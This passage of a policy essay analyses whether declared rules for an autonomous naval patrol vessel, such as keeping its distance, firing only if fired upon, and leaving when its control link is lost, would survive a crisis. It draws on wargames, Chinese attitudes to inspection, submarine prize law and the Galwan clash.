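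In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and undermine trust. The paper calls for human control and for talks between states, but it does not propose that states inspect each other's systems.

### Trust before inspection, or the reverse

China has long maintained that openness about intentions matters more than openness about weapons. Its best-known security promise is a statement of intent: since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has said it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has repeatedly invited other nuclear powers to promise the same. Many American officials give the promise little weight because nobody can check it. A promise that the patrol vessel will fire only if fired upon would probably divide the two governments the same way, with China asking the United States to accept it and the United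 States asking for evidence.

Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has traced this attitude partly to China's history as the weaker side. A country with a small arsenal depends on its rival not knowing exactly where its weapons are or how well they would survive an attack, so inspections would help the stronger country more. It makes sense for the weaker country to ask for better political relations first, because they make it less dangerous to reveal its vulnerabilities.

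Western governments, by contrast, tend to expect inspections to build trust, as the American and Soviet missile inspections of the late 1980s arguably did.

Coe and Vaynman found the same fear of exposure in countries as different as Britain and Iraq, which suggests that culture alone does not explain China's attitude. Some American remarks would do little to reassure Beijing. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued in July 2026 that the AI talks were worth having because they would help Washington understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to "exploit" them. Chu was speaking as a private citizen about AI in general, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what American inspectors would do with access to a patrol vessel.

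China has accepted inspections when the conditions suited it. It allows international inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1997 it signed a treaty with Russia and three Central Asian states that limits troops near their shared borders and provides for inspections. China and Russia had already settled most of their border dispute by then, so trust came before the inspections.

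China's argument from weakness also becomes somewhat less convincing as its navy grows, especially since many encounters would take place near its own coast. But Beijing may keep refusing access because, like Washington, it does not want a rival to study its software. Either country could declare a distance rule without settling this disagreement, since such a rule requires no inspection.

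## Would a disclosed rule hold in a crisis?

A government will find it easy to keep a declared distance rule while tensions are low. The rule matters most when both sides think war is possible, and by then the government may have reasons to drop it. In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a tabletop exercise on this problem for Thomas Shugart's study of uncrewed systems.

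### The Spratly Islands, 2030

*Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is a participant's account from Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project. Current and former senior American officials attended, along with high-ranking officers, diplomatic experts, academics and AI specialists from leading companies. In the scenario, China was holding live-fire exercises in the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both China and the United States had large numbers of autonomous ships and aircraft in the area.

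Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming program, ran the exercise. The players worked in groups to imagine how the crisis would develop depending on which of Shugart's proposed measures the two countries had adopted beforehand.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them or agreed and then cheated. Shugart told the outlet that Washington "likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. Predictable American drones would also remove one source of confusion, however the Chinese ones behaved.

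Less encouragingly, Shugart writes of the exercise that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when either side might set them aside to make fuller use of its uncrewed systems.

These are forecasts by experts who were discussing a crisis, not living through one. One participant said at the end that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. There is little other evidence to compare the result with.

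### A step short of killing anybody

Strategists picture a crisis as a ladder, with protests near the bottom and war near the top. CNAS calls uncrewed systems a possible "half-rung", because a government can send one, or shoot one down, to show that it is serious without killing anybody. On this view, a rule that keeps drones out of confrontations could remove that option and leave governments to send crewed ships instead.

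*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) gives the best evidence for the half-rung. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, who also lost the four people aboard.

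None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly those three was one in 35. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They too chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued.

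In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The restraint may not last if a second drone is lost. One of the drone teams threatened force if Katunia attacked again and planned to send fighters with later drones, which would have put pilots near the next target. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring harsher responses, especially from a state with few drones. His games also involved an unarmed, remotely piloted aircraft, and in an interview for *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), he left open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

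Attacking an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel is a less dependable way to keep escalation limited than shooting down a Predator drone, because the vessel's return fire could kill the sailors who shot at it. A government should therefore try hardest to keep the distance rule, which protects people. Without that rule, an attack on a machine could quickly turn into a deadly clash. A promise not to jam or board the other side's drones protects only machines, and a government looking for a bloodless way to apply pressure would probably break it early.

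### Why submarines stopped obeying prize law

For centuries, a frigate's captain could obey prize law at little risk and get paid for doing so. He stopped a merchant ship, which was usually weaker than his own, and examined its papers. If the ship was a lawful prize, he put some sailors aboard to take it to port, where a court decided the case and he could earn a share of the ship's value.

A submarine in the First World War had few sailors to spare and no room for prisoners. On the surface, one hit from a merchant ship's gun could leave it unable to dive. Britain armed many of its merchant ships and sent out Q-ships, warships disguised as harmless freighters. Q-ship crews waited for a submarine to surface and come close, as the law required, and then uncovered their guns. They exploited a published rule, just as a rival could exploit the patrol vessel's.

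Germany still restrained its submarines at first, to keep the United States out of the war. In May 1916 it promised not to sink merchant ships without warning them and saving the people aboard, unless the ships fled or resisted. It reserved the right to reconsider if Washington could not make Britain relax its blockade. By January 1917, Germany's leaders believed unrestricted attacks would defeat Britain within months, before American troops could make a difference. They announced on 31 January that the attacks would begin the next day, and the United States declared war in April.

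The main naval powers tried the same rule again in a protocol signed in London in 1936, which confirmed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Submarines that surfaced to comply were still vulnerable. Germany abandoned the rule in stages during the first year of the Second World War. The United States, a democracy that had entered the First World War partly over submarine attacks on merchant ships, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, so German ruthlessness cannot be the whole explanation.

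CNAS noted in 2021 that wartime restraint has often collapsed even when both sides wanted it, though not always. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but did not use them against each other. Each could have answered a gas attack in kind, so holding back did not leave either dependent on the other's goodwill.

### Clubs instead of rifles

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with stones and clubs in the Galwan Valley, on their countries' disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. India's foreign minister said the Indian troops carried firearms but did not use them, in keeping with the two countries' agreements of 1996 and 2005. The 1996 agreement forbids either side from opening fire within two kilometres of the de facto border.

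The two countries had also agreed to limit their forces near the border, but that limit held less well. Both sent large reinforcements in 2020, and cooperation continued to deteriorate afterwards, according to CNAS.

The difference may lie in what obeying each rule put at risk. A patrol that did not fire its rifles could lose a fight and some of its men, but it was unlikely to lose the border, since the other patrol was not shooting either. A government that kept its forces small while its rival reinforced could have lost territory. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because both countries have nuclear weapons and their officers might have avoided gunfire without any agreement.

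Even the firearms rule weakened in September 2020, when soldiers fired shots at the border for the first time in decades and each government blamed the other.

The submarine and border patrol examples both suggest that a rule can survive a crisis if obeying it does not expose a side to defeat. A government can tolerate some losses, as Galwan showed, but if it expects to lose the war by following the rule, it will probably break it.

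### The patrol vessel under jamming

Uncrewed systems will need some autonomy to remain useful once two militaries are jamming each other. CNAS expects the pressure of large-scale combat to override any limits on autonomous fire, and Founders Pledge adds that many remotely piloted systems may switch to autonomous operation when they lose contact. A navy might therefore keep a promise of human control in good faith until jamming starts, and then have to choose between breaking it and leaving its boats defenceless.

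The patrol vessel's own three rules would come under different amounts of pressure.

| Declared rule | What a rival could do in a crisis | What obeying could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stays 500 metres from crewed warships | Sail a warship at the vessel | Its place on patrol |
| Fires only if fired upon | Shoot first | The vessel, or much of the fleet in a surprise attack |
| Leaves after ten minutes without a control link | Jam the whole area | The use of every vessel there, without a shot |

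The distance rule has the best chance of lasting. The vessel can follow it without a communications link, and losing one position in open water rarely decides the outcome. The rule is less likely to last if the vessel is guarding a carrier, because a rival could use it to open a gap in the defences. A navy could limit its declaration to vessels on routine patrol. It would also have to specify what the vessel does if jamming disables its radar, perhaps stopping until it can measure distances again.

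Whether a navy would keep a rule against firing first depends on how much it could lose if the enemy fired first. Suppose a hypothetical navy of eight ships faces one of ten, and each ship can sink half an enemy ship in a salvo. If the smaller navy shoots first, it sinks four ships and then outnumbers the enemy eight to six. CNAS considers this advantage central to modern naval warfare and notes that Chinese doctrine favours sudden attack. A navy could keep the rule for a few cheap patrol boats while leaving its main force free to shoot first. If the boats were a large part of its firepower, it would have the same reason as any other navy to shoot first.

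The lost-link rule would probably fail first. Like the surfacing rule for submarines, it lets a rival defeat the vessel by making it obey. A more durable version would let the vessel stay but restrict what it does. Without a link, for instance, it might double its distance from crewed warships and keep its gun raised unless somebody fires at it. Jamming would then make the vessel less dangerous to sailors without driving it from the area.

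If a vessel loses its communications link before its government abandons a disclosed rule, the vessel will keep following the rule.

### The right to suspend

CNAS attached a right to suspend to every measure except the nuclear promise. This right makes agreement easier, since a navy can sign without being bound by the rule in a future war. But a government would use it when its rival was most nervous, and the rival might take the notice as preparation for an attack.

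Something like this happened in May 1967, when Egypt asked the United Nations to withdraw the peacekeepers on its side of the border with Israel. Egypt was entitled to ask because the force was there with its consent. Israel attacked less than three weeks later. Egypt had also moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, so the request was only one of several alarming signs.

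How alarming a notice should be depends on who tends to send one. Suppose, for illustration, that before any notice arrives there is a 5% chance that a rival is planning an attack that week.

| Chance that a peaceful navy would suspend | Chance that an attacker would suspend first | Chance of attack after a notice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 90% | 14% |
| 2% | 90% | 70% |

In the first case, a notice is mildly reassuring. An attacker that wants surprise has good reason not to give one, so most notices come from worried navies that want freedom to defend themselves. In the last case, peaceful navies almost never use the clause, so a notice is close to a declaration of war. For the $2 billion autonomous warship discussed earlier, waiting was cheaper only when the chance of an attack was below 20%.

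Two navies could make suspension notices less frightening by also using the clause in calm periods, such as during exercises, and by suspending one rule in one area instead of every rule at once. But too many suspensions would leave a rule with little value.

Notice that a rule has been suspended is useful even when it is unwelcome. If the patrol vessel's owner suspends the distance rule without notice, a frigate's captain who sees the vessel at 200 metres will conclude that it is malfunctioning or attacking. A captain who knows about the suspension can move away earlier and has one more innocent explanation for the approach.

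### How much notice?

INCSEA and the India-China agreement of 1996 both require a government to give six months' written notice before leaving. These notice periods did not stop governments from violating the agreements while remaining in them. A crisis may last two weeks, and a navy that felt endangered would break the rule rather than wait six months.

A day's notice before changing the distance and firing rules might be tolerable, since the vessel could still shoot back. The notice would give ships time to separate and governments time to talk, which a sudden software update would not.

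But a fixed notice period also sets a deadline. If the owner announces at noon that the distance rule will end in 24 hours, it can use those hours to place its vessels exactly 500 metres from the rival's warships. The rival's commanders would then have to decide before noon the next day whether to strike first. To avoid this, the two navies could agree that a suspension takes effect only after the vessels have withdrawn to, say, ten kilometres from the other side's crewed ships. The rival could observe the withdrawal, and an attacker would lose the advantage of being close.

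The suspension would also need a way to end, because a vessel that switches to wartime rules and then loses its communications link might keep following them after the crisis is over. Its owner could program it to return to the declared rules after 12 hours unless it receives a renewal, but a rival could jam the renewals and force it back to peacetime behavior mid-battle. A navy might accept that risk for expendable patrol boats, but probably not for the ships it was counting on to win.
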